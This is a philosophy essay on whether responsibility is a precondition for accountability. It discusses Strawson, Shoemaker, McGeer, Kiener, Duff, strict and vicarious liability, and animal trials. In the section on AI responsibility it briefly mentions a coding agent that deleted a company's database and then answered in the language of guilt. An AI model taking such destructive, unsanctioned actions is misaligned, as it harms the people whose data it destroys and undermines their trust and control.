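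Strawson could give a less extreme answer, because he thought there was "endless room" for criticism within the framework and that psychology had given people good reason to distrust many of their reactions, which can hide self-deception or sadism. A citizen of Autun who resented human neighbours only for their ill will could have pointed out that the rats had shown none. But this criticism works only in a community where anger already depends at least partly on whether others show goodwill. Strawson doubted that we could recognise a society without any form of these attitudes as human, though that doesn't prove its members would be wrong.

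If responsible agents are just those whom local norms pick out, the precondition claim means only that a community should hold accountable those whom its norms allow it to hold accountable. The claim could still correct an individual who misread the norms, but it could never show that the norms themselves are wrong, so it is trivial as a restraint on communities. If the practice of holding agents responsible has standards that the community can fail to meet, the claim remains a rule that can restrain the community.

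R. Jay Wallace developed the second version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds it difficult to make sense of facts about moral responsibility that are wholly independent of our practices. But he ties responsibility to when it is *appropriate* to hold people responsible, not to when people actually do so, and he considers a commitment to fairness central to the practice. It is fair to blame people only if they can grasp moral reasons and control their actions accordingly. On this account, the court at Autun was unfair to the rats even if nobody in the town thought so.

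Wallace's reading largely removes the reversal, in which being held responsible comes before being responsible. McGeer is inclined to group him with those who think blame tracks a real feature of agents, because the ability to grasp moral reasons does not depend on whether anyone blames you. Wallace still holds that responsibility is a precondition for accountability, and he supports this claim with his argument from fairness.

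### Shoemaker's comparison with humour

Shoemaker (2017), in *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, tries to preserve more of the reversal without making a majority infallible. He starts with a list of funny things, including Monty Python's Ministry of Silly Walks, Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* and a ketchup bottle that makes a farting noise. He doubts that anything unites them apart from their connection with amusement. Incongruity doesn't set them apart, for example, because a Dalí painting is incongruous too and may only baffle people. But being funny can't just mean amusing most people, because we can sensibly say that a popular comedian isn't funny. He concludes that something is funny if and only if, and because, it *merits* amusement.

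Shoemaker gives the same account of blame, on which someone is blameworthy if and only if, and because, they merit anger. Response-independent theorists usually say that blameworthy people acted knowingly, voluntarily and under their own control. He offers counterexamples to each condition and argues that merited anger is what blameworthy acts have in common.

Heyndels and De Mesel, in *On Shoemaker's Response-Dependent Theory of Responsibility*, pose a dilemma for this account. They imagine that most people became angry at what severely mentally ill people did. If mentally ill people would then be blameworthy, being blameworthy is just a matter of making most people angry, which Shoemaker denies. If they would not be, because the new anger would be unmerited, then no change in our responses could change who is blameworthy, and it is unclear in what sense blameworthiness depends on our responses.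 Shoemaker says that anger is fitting when our sensibilities are working properly, but that leaves open what "properly" means.

They suggest that he could escape by adopting Michael McKenna's view that being blameworthy and meriting anger explain each other, with neither more basic. They also think he dismisses knowledge and control too quickly. People who show pain behaviour are normally in pain, even though the behaviour can occur without pain, and someone who missed that connection would not understand what pain is. Similarly, a person who knowingly and voluntarily does harm may normally be blameworthy, even if there are exceptions. This seems right, because a condition can still have explanatory value when a counterexample shows that it is not strictly necessary or sufficient.

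On Shoemaker's account, the precondition claim is almost trivial when applied to anger, because it amounts to the rule that we should be angry only at people who merit anger. It is not trivial for other responses. For example, a rule that managers may fine only employees who merit anger would forbid many fines that might be useful.

### Schlick and Smart on influence

Before Strawson, some philosophers rejected a deeper basis for blame and relied on its effects instead. Moritz Schlick identified responsible people with those whom it would be useful to punish or reward, and treated responsibility as a question of where to apply a motive. J. J. C. Smart proposed a similar test in 1961. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that blaming someone means judging their behaviour negatively and taking them to be responsible, and that they are responsible if they would have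 refrained when given a motive to. A pupil who neglects homework out of laziness might have done it for a reward, but one who cannot follow the lesson would not have, so there is no point in blaming the second pupil.

This gives a plausible result for the pupils, but a dog that would have stayed off the sofa for a biscuit also seems to meet the condition. Strawson objected to such accounts because they describe blame only in terms of policy and control, as if everyone took the objective attitude towards all offenders. He asked who, other than the authorities, anyone could recommend this to.

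Critics also object that the approach can license blaming the innocent. Suppose a company's staff keep leaking passwords, and the managers could frighten them into being careful by dismissing Ana, who they know has leaked nothing. By Smart's test, Ana is not responsible for a leak, because there was no leak of hers that a motive could have prevented. But the approach justifies sanctions by their effect on future behaviour, and dismissing her may have a very good effect. According to Wallace, the problem arises because blame concerns the person who did wrong, while a policy of influence must consider everyone our responses might influence.

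The objection therefore concerns what justifies sanctions more than how responsibility is defined. If good effects are enough to make a sanction appropriate, it can be appropriate to hold Ana accountable for something she isn't responsible for, so responsibility is not always a precondition for accountability. Schlick's definition would keep the precondition claim true, but the claim would then not protect her.

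### Building responsibility by scolding

Vargas's "agency cultivation model" and McGeer's theory also rest on the effects of blame, but the relevant effect is that people become better able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. McGeer also describes what kind of ability this is.

She starts from a puzzle about adults. Suppose Tom can respond to moral reasons but breaks a promise anyway, with no excuse. We could compare him to a fragile glass that, because of some chance factor, doesn't break when someone drops it. But if chance also explains why Tom's ability failed him, he hardly seems to deserve blame. If laziness explains it instead, we have to ask whether he could have overcome it, and the puzzle returns.

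McGeer thinks the problem arises from treating the ability as a fixed property, like fragility. She sees it as a skill, like speaking a language, which takes practice to acquire and may fade without use. She quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished skills from habits by saying that with a skill "the agent is still learning". This skill requires feedback from other people because moral norms depend partly on what people work out together. When Tom's friend says "you could have done otherwise", she is urging him to do better and implying that he is able to. He may feel remorse and resolve to keep his promises, and she may forgive him, which gives him confidence that he can. Or he may protest that he made no such promise, and they will have to settle who is wrong. McGeer calls this kind of blame *proleptic*, a term from Bernard Williams, because it helps create the ability it presupposes.

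*Inadequate Agency and Appropriate Anger* (Brandenburg, 2019) describes a case in which the ability is only beginning to form. A four-year-old on a train is shouting about everything he sees and pushing his father's shoulder. His father angrily tells him to be quiet because other people are working or reading. The boy's eyes widen, he steals glances around the carriage, and for the next fifteen minutes he only whispers. Then the train approaches a big station and he gets louder and louder again.

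For the scolding to work as moral feedback, the boy must notice his father's anger and connect it with the shouting. The anger must matter to him and draw his attention to the other passengers as a reason to be quiet, instead of merely frightening him, and he must retain some of the lesson. He doesn't yet have to be able to notice and act on that reason by himself. Brandenburg calls this being responsive to reproach, which means that reproach makes a moral reason more salient to someone, now or later, and may motivate them to act on it. She cites research suggesting that mothers who respond reproachfully to antisocial acts foster their children's moral development, though she adds that constant reproach would not help.

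An observer on the train could not easily tell whether the boy was thinking of the passengers or only of his father's displeasure. Brandenburg allows that the boy's response may not be moral at first. This is awkward for McGeer, who says that to be responsible, an agent needs only to be susceptible to the developing power of reactive attitudes, "experienced as a form of moral address". An angry voice can also teach a dog to be quiet, but Brandenburg thinks that anger at a dog probably conveys only a threat. A child presumably moves by degrees from learning through threats to learning through moral address. Strawson described children as "potentially and increasingly capable" of moral relationships, and wrote of rehearsals that gradually become true performances.

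Philosophers disagree about what the father is doing in the meantime. According to Brandenburg, Vargas thinks that people usually only pretend to hold such young children responsible. Brandenburg replies that the father's anger is real, and that he can reproach his son without thinking him blameworthy. McGeer's condition seems to imply that the boy deserves blame once he is sensitive to this kind of feedback. Brandenburg advises against saying so, because it would hide the difference between the boy and a colleague who was already able to respond to a reason but disregarded it.

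If McGeer is right, the precondition claim still holds, but being responsible requires much less than most philosophers assume. If Brandenburg is right, the claim is true of blame but not of reproach, provided that reproach counts as a way of holding someone accountable. Her distinction seems worth keeping, because it explains why the father can be right to scold his son but would be wrong to resent him for the rest of the journey. On either account, being held responsible comes before being responsible only over the course of a child's development. Years of scolding help to produce a responsible adult, but the child must already be able to learn something from each scolding.

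This also protects the innocent more than Schlick's and Smart's accounts did. If the boy had a sister who was reading quietly, scolding her would draw her attention to a reason she was already following. It might still frighten her brother, but it would not be feedback on anything she had done.

An adult wrongdoer who has ignored all blame so far is a harder case for McGeer. She replies that blame requires only that a person be able to respond to it, not that they have done so, and that we need good evidence of a psychological disorder before exempting someone. Blaming the dead cannot improve them, but she suggests it can still signal to the living which norms the speaker will defend.

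### Whether a community could make an AI system responsible

Oimann and Tollon argue that the debate about responsibility gaps repeats this older dispute. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but no one is. Some people worry that AI systems cause such harms when nobody has enough control over what the systems do. Oimann and Tollon examine seven authors and ask whether each gives metaphysical priority to being responsible or to holding responsible, meaning which of the two the author thinks settles the facts about responsibility.

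Oimann and Tollon find three positions. Robert Sparrow and Heather Roff think that someone must be responsible before they can be held responsible, and that there are responsibility gaps because neither autonomous weapons nor the people behind them have the necessary capacities or control. John Danaher, Steven Kraaijeveld and Johannes Himmelreich agree that being responsible comes first but doubt that there are gaps. Himmelreich, for example, argues that a commander who cannot control what a weapon does can still control the risk of harm. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from our practices of holding one another responsible, which they consider flexible enough to avoid a gap. Oimann and Tollon conclude that the problem lies less in the technology than in how we think about responsibility.

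This helps to explain why the authors often talk past one another, but the classification relies on their vocabulary. It counts those who ground responsibility in "control" or "autonomy" as putting being responsible first. Danaher's place among them is debatable, since his argument starts from people's psychological desire for retribution. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who combines response-dependence with a belief in gaps, and they consider the combination highly improbable. However, it makes sense on Shoemaker's version of response-dependence. After a fatal accident, people may be furious and want someone to blame even though neither the machine nor its makers nor its operator merits their anger.

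Oimann and Tollon also note that people tend to attribute moral responsibility to robots. They think this is most troubling for response-dependent theorists, who would have to take seriously the idea of blaming robots. But it is troubling only for those who think typical reactions settle whether blame is appropriate. As Oimann and Tollon say, an emotion can be reasonable but unfitting, like fear of a floating stick that looks like a snake. Anger at a robot could also be reasonable but unfitting, however many people felt it.

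A community could make an AI system responsible just by treating it as responsible only if responsibility, like fashion, depended entirely on how people treat things. On that view, Autun could have made its rats responsible in the same way, which is a good reason to reject it. On Wallace's account, the system would have to be able to grasp moral reasons and act on them, and a community could not give it that ability simply by adopting a custom of blaming it. On Shoemaker's, it would have to merit the community's anger. Giving it legal personhood for practical reasons would not meet either requirement.

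A system seems to pass Schlick and Smart's test for responsibility if threats or rewards can change what it does, whatever the community's verdict. This assumes that a reward used in training counts as a motive. Many AI systems would then be responsible, but in so weak a sense that a victim would learn almost nothing from being told so.

McGeer's view allows a community to make the most difference, because blame could develop an ability in a system that was already susceptible to blame as moral address. When Jer Crane demanded an explanation for his company's deleted database, the coding agent replied in the language of guilt, but those words alone do not show that his rebuke worked as feedback. The rebuke would have had to make the reason against deleting other people's data more salient to the agent and affect how it handled such commands later. If engineers instead changed the software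 so that it could no longer run those commands, they would make it safer without developing that ability, much as a glassmaker makes glass safer by tempering it.

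## People who answer for what was not their fault

Adults who are clearly responsible agents sometimes have to apologise, pay or resign over something that was not their fault. If it is ever appropriate to hold such a person accountable for a violation they were not responsible for, then responsibility is not a precondition for accountability.

In the best-known case, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014) adds that the child darts out suddenly, and that the driver is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed in a vehicle he has maintained well. Williams expected such a driver to feel what he called *agent-regret*, which a bystander would not feel. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* distinguishes this from guilt, which is a response to wrongful conduct. People who feel agent-regret regret what they did while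 recognising that they were not at fault. On Sussman's reading, Williams thought the driver should still blame himself in some way, and so want to apologise and offer compensation.

This doesn't contradict the precondition claim, which is about what others may do to the driver, not how he should feel. The claim is in doubt only if the child's parents may also hold him accountable.

### The Lorry Driver Paradox

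The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks the parents may at least demand an answer. In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), he presents the case as a paradox made up of three claims that are plausible individually but cannot all be true. The conflict is roughly this:

1. The driver is not at fault for the child's death.
2. People are not morally responsible for a harm unless they are at fault for it.
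3. The driver owes the parents an answer for the death, which he could owe only if he were morally responsible for it.

Someone who thinks the driver owes the parents nothing will reject the third claim, but Kiener rejects the second. He argued in a talk, announced in Kent Ethics Seminars' *The Scope of Moral Responsibility* (2022), that the driver is "genuinely morally responsible for the accident" even though the driver could neither foresee nor prevent it.

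Kiener calls this kind of responsibility *strict moral answerability*, borrowing "strict" from the law, where it means that no fault is necessary. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* gives a sufficient condition for it. A person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians, as all drivers do, and he hit one, so he meets both parts of the condition even though he fulfilled the obligation. A colleague who kept him talking at the depot for a minute also contributed to the death, since the lorry would otherwise have passed before the child ran out. But chatting at a depot carries no obligation to guard against road accidents, so the colleague is not answerable for the death.

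The driver can answer briefly, perhaps by saying that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know that he took due care. Their demand therefore differs from that of the hospital, which questioned the nurse with the mislabelled vial to find out what happened. By Kiener's condition, the nurse also owes her patient an answer, even after the hospital has traced the error to the label.

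David Shoemaker reaches the opposite verdict because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. As Kiener explains, Shoemaker asks whether the person would still endorse their reason for acting, or whether it would make sense for them to review and change how they decided. The driver had no reason for hitting the pedestrian and has nothing to change about his driving, so Shoemaker concludes that he isn't answerable for the death.

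### Whether unmet reasons persist

Kiener argues against this verdict, starting from an idea of John Gardner's. Suppose a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today but doesn't manage to. Gardner held that the father then has a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow, making it up to the children in another way or at least apologising, because his original reason does not "evaporate". Kiener adds that people who dismissed the reasons they had failed to meet would not be treating themselves as moral and rational agents, to whom such reasons apply.

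He then asks what the next best thing would be for the driver, and suggests that it is to answer to the parents. By doing so, the driver acknowledges that the accident has connected him to them. The accident has also harmed them far more than him, and their right to demand an answer helps a little to correct that imbalance. If he shrugged off the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, which the philosopher Susan Wolf calls "appalling", he would disrespect the family and so harm them a second time. Kiener says this argument is not conclusive, but he thinks strict answerability best explains what the driver ought to do after the accident.

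The argument's first step has a difficulty, because the father failed to do what he had reason to do, but the driver took every precaution he was obliged to take. Kiener replies that the driver failed in another sense, because his precautions did not achieve their purpose. But it is not obvious that an obligation to take care is unmet whenever care is not enough. Gardner's own view of reasons supports a better reply. If people have a reason not to kill, and not merely a reason to try not to, then the driver failed to do something he had reason to do, however careful he was.

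The last step is also open to doubt, because other explanations exist for why the driver may not just walk away. If he did, the parents could blame him for walking away, which would be his fault in the ordinary sense, without thinking him responsible for the death. David Enoch suggests that the driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but can, and should, *take* responsibility by declaring that he does. The usual objection is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing by announcing it. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, defends a similar power to take responsibility alongside strict answerability. He thinks the two fit together because the driver had some responsibility all along.

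Enoch's explanation works well for an apology the driver offers, but less well for one the parents demand. If they ask him what happened and he replies that he has decided not to take responsibility, he seems to be refusing them something they already had a right to, which favours Kiener's view.

If Kiener is right, the driver is responsible, so the case is not a counterexample to the claim that accountability requires responsibility. But responsibility then requires less control and knowledge than most philosophers think. If Shoemaker is right that the driver is not responsible, and the parents may still demand an answer, the claim is false for this form of accountability. On both views, the parents may not blame the driver for the death, so the claim still holds for blame.

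### Duff's distinction between answering and being liable

The legal philosopher R. A. Duff separates demands for an answer from blame. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), he imagines that you come home to find your parked car badly damaged, and a driver tells you he hit it. You shouldn't blame him straight away, but you can expect him to explain, and you could criticise him if he shrugged and left. In Duff's terms, he is already *answerable*, but he becomes *liable*, meaning open to blame or to a criminal conviction, only if he has no good explanation.

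A driver would have a good explanation if he swerved to avoid a small boy, or if his steering suddenly failed even though he had maintained it conscientiously, but not if he swerved to avoid a snail. If an unforeseeable fit had left him unconscious, he would not even be answerable, because he was not involved as an agent.

Duff thinks moral answerability is typically strict in this way. People have to answer for harm they cause by blameless accident, but they can avoid blame by giving a good answer. He also holds that answerability is necessary for liability. This is also a claim that responsibility is a precondition, with "responsible" meaning answerable, but it is much weaker than the usual one. It requires that the person acted and had some control over the outcome, but not that they could have foreseen it.

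Duff and Gardner disagree about whether someone who causes harm by blameless accident has done anything wrong. Gardner thought that hurting people is a basic wrong that requires no fault, so the lorry driver did wrong but has an excuse. Duff finds it odd to call such an accident wrongdoing, and thinks the explanation shows that no wrong took place. If Duff is right, the driver violated no norm, so the case could not refute the precondition claim, which concerns only accountability for violations, whatever the driver owes the parents.

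### Offences that require no fault

Criminal defendants usually have nothing to answer for until the prosecution proves that they did what the law prohibits and did it with a guilty mind, which normally means intention, knowledge or recklessness. Strict liability offences remove the need to prove a guilty mind for at least part of the offence.

Duff gives examples from English law. A man can be guilty of being "found drunk in any highway" even if police officers carried him there. A business can be guilty of polluting a river even if it had no way of knowing it was doing so. Under the Drugs (Prevention of Misuse) Act 1964, someone with a packet containing a prohibited drug was guilty of possessing it even if they reasonably believed it was baking powder.

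These cases are a more serious challenge to the precondition claim than the lorry driver's, because a conviction condemns people and usually exposes them to punishment. The state is holding people accountable in the full moral sense for violations they were not responsible for. But these cases are counterexamples only if the convictions are appropriate, and Duff argues that such convictions are unjust. His reasons are essentially the arguments from fairness and fittingness, applied to courts.

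Parliament changed the rule on drugs in 1971. The Misuse of Drugs Act still defines possession without mentioning knowledge, but defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they did not know, suspect or have reason to suspect that they had a controlled drug. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a shopkeeper who sold unsafe food can also avoid conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions. Duff says these laws make answerability strict, but not liability. Once the prosecution proves that the packet contained a drug, the defendant has to explain, and is acquitted if the explanation is good enough.

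Many lawyers object that innocent people should not have to prove their innocence. In *Strict Liability and Strict Responsibility*, Duff (2024) states the orthodox principle that neither liability nor responsibility should be strict in criminal law. But in an earlier article he pointed out that defendants who plead self-defence or duress already have to produce some evidence. He also observed that strict answerability makes the law more like ordinary morality, in which people who knock over a vase have to explain themselves.

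The comparison with the vase is limited because a guest who can't prove that a child pushed him into it may lose his host's goodwill, whereas the owner of the packet may get a criminal record if he can't prove what he believed. So although strict answerability is less harsh than strict liability, it can still lead a court to punish someone who was not at fault.

### Employers and ministers

Vicarious liability differs from strict criminal liability because somebody was at fault, though not the person who has to pay. Suppose a baker's delivery driver runs a red light and injures a cyclist. The baker chose the driver carefully, trained him well and had no reason to expect him to run a red light. In English law and many other legal systems, the cyclist can still claim compensation from the baker because the driver was doing his job at the time.

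Courts decide whether an employer is vicariously liable by asking how closely the employee's wrong was connected to the work, not whether the employer was careless. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who had put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. He published the data to pursue a grudge against the company, so he was not doing its business.

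A government minister may have to answer for other people's mistakes without paying anyone. In 1954, the British agriculture minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned after an inquiry criticised officials over Crichel Down, farmland the state had bought for bombing practice. His ministry had refused to sell part of it back to the former owner's family. In the parliamentary debate, the Home Secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, said that ministers need not defend an official's misconduct if they disapproved of it and had not known about it beforehand. He said they were still responsible to Parliament for the fact that something had gone wrong, and had to account for it.

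This is accountability in the institutional sense, with Parliament as the forum. Dugdale is a poor example of a blameless minister, since historians later found that he knew about and supported much of what his officials did. But a minister who had known nothing would still have had to appear before Parliament and explain.

Duff's distinction separates all these cases by what a good answer can achieve.

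| Party | What they must answer for | Effect of showing that they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry driver | The child's death | The parents should not blame him |
| Owner of the packet, 1964 Act | Possessing the drug | None, and the court convicts |
| Owner of the packet, 1971 Act | Possessing the drug | The court acquits |
| Baker | Her driver's negligence | None, and she pays |
| Minister | An official's mistake | It may save the minister's job |

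A resignation is hard to classify because it can be either a penalty or a gesture, and the resignation letter could read the same in either case. If Parliament forces out a minister who did everything properly, it imposes a sanction, which needs a justification. A minister who resigns unprompted may be taking responsibility in Enoch's sense, and people may admire that.

### Honoré's outcome responsibility

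In his 1988 article "Responsibility and Luck", the legal philosopher Tony Honoré compared acting to placing a bet. People get the credit when their actions turn out well, even if luck helped, as when a footballer's shot goes in off a defender's knee. Honoré thought they should therefore accept the discredit when luck goes against them. He called this *outcome responsibility* and considered it fair because the same rule applies to everyone, and because people with ordinary abilities will win more of these bets than they lose.

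Honoré also thought that outcome responsibility is part of having an identity. Someone who disowned every result that depended on luck could claim very few achievements. But he did not think that outcome responsibility makes a person blameworthy, or that it is enough to create a legal duty to pay. That duty also requires something else, such as fault or an unusually dangerous activity.

Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, argues that fault is just one of the ways people can become responsible for something bad. Klampfer rejects a thesis he finds in Kant, that people who do their duty cannot be blamed for the harm that results, however foreseeable it was. He examines several possible justifications for the thesis and finds that all of them fail.

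Honoré's argument is most convincing for small losses that balance out over a lifetime. If a careful guest breaks a vase and offers to replace it, he has probably benefited from similar offers by others. The lorry driver's case is different, because no amount of ordinary good luck balances the death of a child. The argument may explain why the driver should not disown the accident, but it does not show that his share of good and bad luck is fair.

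Outcome responsibility is also too easily acquired to help much in defending the precondition claim. The owner of the packet has ordinary abilities, and he came to possess a drug by picking up the packet. If that made him responsible in the sense the claim requires, the claim would no longer protect him from conviction.

### Whether these people are liable but not accountable

A defender of the precondition claim could say that the baker is liable to pay but that nobody is holding her accountable. The court order compensates the cyclist without condemning the baker. If her insurer pays the whole sum, nobody will think she has escaped what she deserved, whereas people would think that of a convicted burglar who paid someone to go to prison for him.

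Fines are harder to classify. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that we would not let a volunteer serve an offender's prison sentence, but we don't stop a friend from paying an offender's fine. In practice, then, the state treats a fine rather like a debt, and a small fine for polluting a river without fault might resemble a charge for causing pollution. But the polluter is also convicted, and a friend cannot take over the conviction.

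The defence therefore works for the baker but not for the owner of the packet, whom the court convicts of an offence. It also has the drawback of using "accountable" more narrowly than people ordinarily do. The cyclist might reasonably say that the court held the baker accountable, and a minister who has to explain an official's mistake to Parliament is accountable in the institutional sense. The defender has to concede that responsibility for the violation is not a precondition for either kind of accountability.

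If defenders call a response "only liability" whenever the person was not at fault, they rule out counterexamples by definition. They need a way to distinguish liability from accountability without referring to fault, and the best candidate is whether the response condemns the person for the violation. By that test, strict criminal liability does hold people accountable, so defenders need another reply to it.

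### Whether they are responsible for something else

Another defence is that people in these cases are responsible for having taken on a role or a risk. The baker chose to send vans into traffic for profit. The minister accepted an office whose holder answers for the whole department, and could have declined it. The owner of a chemical works chose a business in which leaks are a known danger.

As with the blameless chief executive who had accepted a risky post, this is a good reply to the argument from fairness, but it doesn't answer the argument from fittingness. Suppose the baker signed a contract accepting the blame for anything her drivers did. She could not complain about the cyclist's angry letter, but the cyclist would still be mistaken to resent her for the red light her driver ran, because agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy.

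The defence also does not cover everyone. The owner of the packet took on no special role, and carrying what looks like baking powder is not a risky activity. The man whom the police carried into the highway is responsible for being there only if he got drunk voluntarily and they carried him there because he was drunk. Duff allows that this would make a difference.

The main problem with this defence is that it changes the precondition claim. The claim now requires only that people be responsible for the violation *or for something suitably connected with it*, and the defender has to specify which connections are suitable. The lorry driver chose to drive, knowing that even careful drivers sometimes kill people. If choosing a risky activity were enough, the parents could blame him for the death, which almost nobody accepts. A defender can avoid this by saying that taking a risk makes people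 accountable only for paying or explaining, but the precondition claim was already weak for those responses.

### Whether the practice is unjust but useful

Duff describes a pragmatic case for strict criminal liability. Proving that a packet contained a drug is much easier than proving that its owner knew. If prosecutors had to prove knowledge, trials would take longer, and more defendants who did know would plead not guilty and be acquitted. Shopkeepers would have less reason to check their food, because they would expect to escape conviction. On this argument, deterrence outweighs justice as long as the penalties are fairly light.

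Someone who accepts this can still accept the precondition claim by saying that convicting the owner of the packet is unjust, and in that sense inappropriate, but that the government has strong enough reasons to do it anyway. Duff expects many people to find this unpersuasive because it sacrifices justice to utility too readily. The 1971 Act makes it even less persuasive, because it kept much of the practical advantage for prosecutors by making defendants prove their ignorance, while still giving innocent owners a chance of acquittal. At least some of the injustice under the earlier Act was therefore unnecessary.

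This defence also makes the claim less decisive. If "appropriate" means "just", the claim implies that a government would wrong people by convicting them without fault, but not that it must never do so. If it means "right, all things considered", a sufficiently useful unjust conviction would refute the claim. Anyone who thinks such convictions are sometimes right therefore has to treat the claim as a principle of justice that other considerations can outweigh.

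### Responsible agents without fault

Every person in these cases is a responsible agent. The lorry driver can tell the parents how he was driving and why, and he can understand what they are asking of him. The owner of the packet could have obeyed the law if he had known what the packet contained. Duff treats responsible agency as a separate requirement that people must meet before anyone can hold them responsible for anything. Kiener's strict answerability also presupposes someone who can give reasons, and Honoré's bet is fair only to people who are able to win it reasonably often.

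Kiener uses strict answerability to argue that harm caused by AI leaves too many people responsible rather than none, but the people he has in mind, such as engineers, executives and users, are also responsible agents. These cases show at most that a responsible agent may have to explain, pay or resign without being at fault. They do not support holding an agent accountable if it cannot be responsible for anything.

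## Children, animals and others who are not responsible agents

A toddler who bites another child cannot answer for it, and neither can a dog that bites a postman or, in many cases, a man who attacks a stranger during a psychotic episode. If they are not responsible agents, the claim that responsibility is a precondition for accountability rules out blaming or punishing them. It still allows others to separate the children, muzzle the dog and take the man to hospital.

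Garrath Williams (2017) notes in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment* that intelligent animals may return favours and retaliate against those who harm them. But they cannot explain what they did or say what they object to, so he thinks that in their case "we can only speak of responses, not responsibility".

### The objective attitude

The usual alternative to blame is what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which people think about how to manage, treat or train someone. Strawson allowed that this attitude could include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Suppose a man with advanced dementia hits his daughter while she is dressing him. She may be frightened and sad, and may ask a doctor whether he is in pain, but she has nothing to forgive him for.

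Shoemaker (2022), in *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed*, describes exempting someone from accountability as nothing more than a change in what people are ready to feel. People are normally ready to resent or thank others for what they do, but they lose this readiness toward someone when they learn certain facts about that person.

Strawson's examples were mostly of people exempt in every respect, but Shoemaker thinks very few people are, and that most exemptions are local. For example, people may not expect an autistic colleague to read intentions from faces, or a severely depressed friend to show much motivation, but would still hold either accountable for theft.

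Shoemaker also argues that exemptions harm the people who receive them. Friends and relatives who stop reacting to someone often withdraw their affection too. The philosopher Jonathan Glover interviewed violent patients with antisocial personality disorder at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital in England, and repeatedly heard about childhoods of abuse, humiliation and disrespect. If a lack of recognition helped cause their disorder, denying them recognition as adults may make it worse. Many people with depression or eating disorders also consider themselves accountable and feel guilty about what they do.

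One remedy comes from disability studies, which aims to accommodate people as they are. Jim Sinclair, who was an autistic child, told parents that a child who does not respond in familiar ways may still be able to relate to them, much like someone who speaks another language. Shoemaker finds this promising for autism but not for every disorder. His own solution is to separate accountability from personal relationships, so that we can exempt people without excluding them. The costs he describes are good reasons to exempt people sparingly and to stay close to those we exempt, but they don't show that blame is appropriate when someone could not have met the demand.

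### Infancy, insanity and dangerous dogs

Criminal courts cannot adjust their attitudes to each defendant as a friend can, so they rely on general tests. In England and Wales, nobody under ten can be guilty of an offence. The minimum age is twelve in Scotland and fourteen in Germany, and the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child recommends at least fourteen. Until 1998, English courts also presumed that children aged ten to thirteen were incapable of crime unless prosecutors proved that the child knew the act was seriously wrong and not just naughty.

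Under that presumption, courts tested a child's moral competence directly, whereas a fixed age is only a rough substitute for that test. But a fixed age spares young children a trial about their own understanding, and it still allows other measures. For example, if a nine-year-old keeps setting fires and is likely to come to serious harm because the parents have lost control, a family court can place the child in care.

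The insanity defence in England dates from 1843, when Daniel M'Naghten, who believed that the Tories were persecuting him, fatally shot the prime minister's private secretary. After a jury acquitted him, the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. Under the resulting M'Naghten rules, defendants must prove that, at the time of the act, a disease of the mind gave them such a defect of reason that they did not know "the nature and quality" of the act or did not know that it was wrong. A man who cut someone's throat believing he was slicing a loaf of bread would not know the nature of his act.

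In 2022, the Court of Appeal confirmed that the part about wrongness applies only to defendants who knew neither that the act was illegal nor that ordinary people would consider it wrong. The rules also give no defence to people who knew that an act was wrong but could not stop themselves. The Model Penal Code, a set of draft laws that many US states have drawn on, is broader. It covers people who, because of a mental disease or defect, lack substantial capacity to *appreciate* that their conduct is wrong or to conform to the law.

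An English judge can respond to a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity with a hospital order, a supervision order or an absolute discharge. The first two restrict a person's freedom, sometimes severely, but the judge imposes them for treatment and public safety, not as a penalty.

Under the Animals Act 1971, a person injured by a dog can claim compensation from its keeper without proving negligence. The court does not consider whether the dog knew that biting was wrong. The victim must show that the injury was of a kind the dog was likely to cause, or one likely to be severe. That likelihood must have been due to a characteristic that is unusual in dogs, or that dogs have only at certain times, such as when guarding puppies. The keeper must also have known about the characteristic, because that knowledge gave the keeper a reason to restrain the dog.

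Under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, courts can have a dog that has bitten someone destroyed, but they can spare it if it would not endanger the public, perhaps on condition that its owner keeps it muzzled. In deciding, they must consider the dog's temperament and past behaviour. The bite is evidence of what the dog may do next, whereas a human offender's attack would also be grounds for punishment.

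### Pigs on trial, forfeited carts and surrendered slaves

European courts once tried animals for crimes. E. P. Evans collected many of these trials, including that of the rats of Autun, in *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* (1906). In 1457, a court at Savigny in Burgundy sentenced a sow to hang for killing a five-year-old boy. The court spared her six piglets, although they had blood on them, because nobody could prove that they had taken part.

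The court weighed evidence and imposed a sentence, so the trial had the form of institutional accountability. But the sow could not explain or justify anything, or understand why she was dying. The French jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir had already objected in about 1283 that justice was wasted on animals for this reason, which is essentially the argument from communication. The hanging was not compensation either, since the owner lost a pig and the boy's family received nothing. If the villagers had only wanted to be safe, they could have killed the sow without a trial.

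The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that such trials helped people to impose order on a world of frightening accidents. On this view, the trials were rituals for the human participants, but they could still serve a serious purpose. A formal trial may have shown the family that the community took their son's death seriously. Church courts also tried whole swarms. When weevils attacked the vineyards of St Julien in 1587, the inhabitants offered them a piece of land of their own, and the weevils' lawyer rejected it as too barren.

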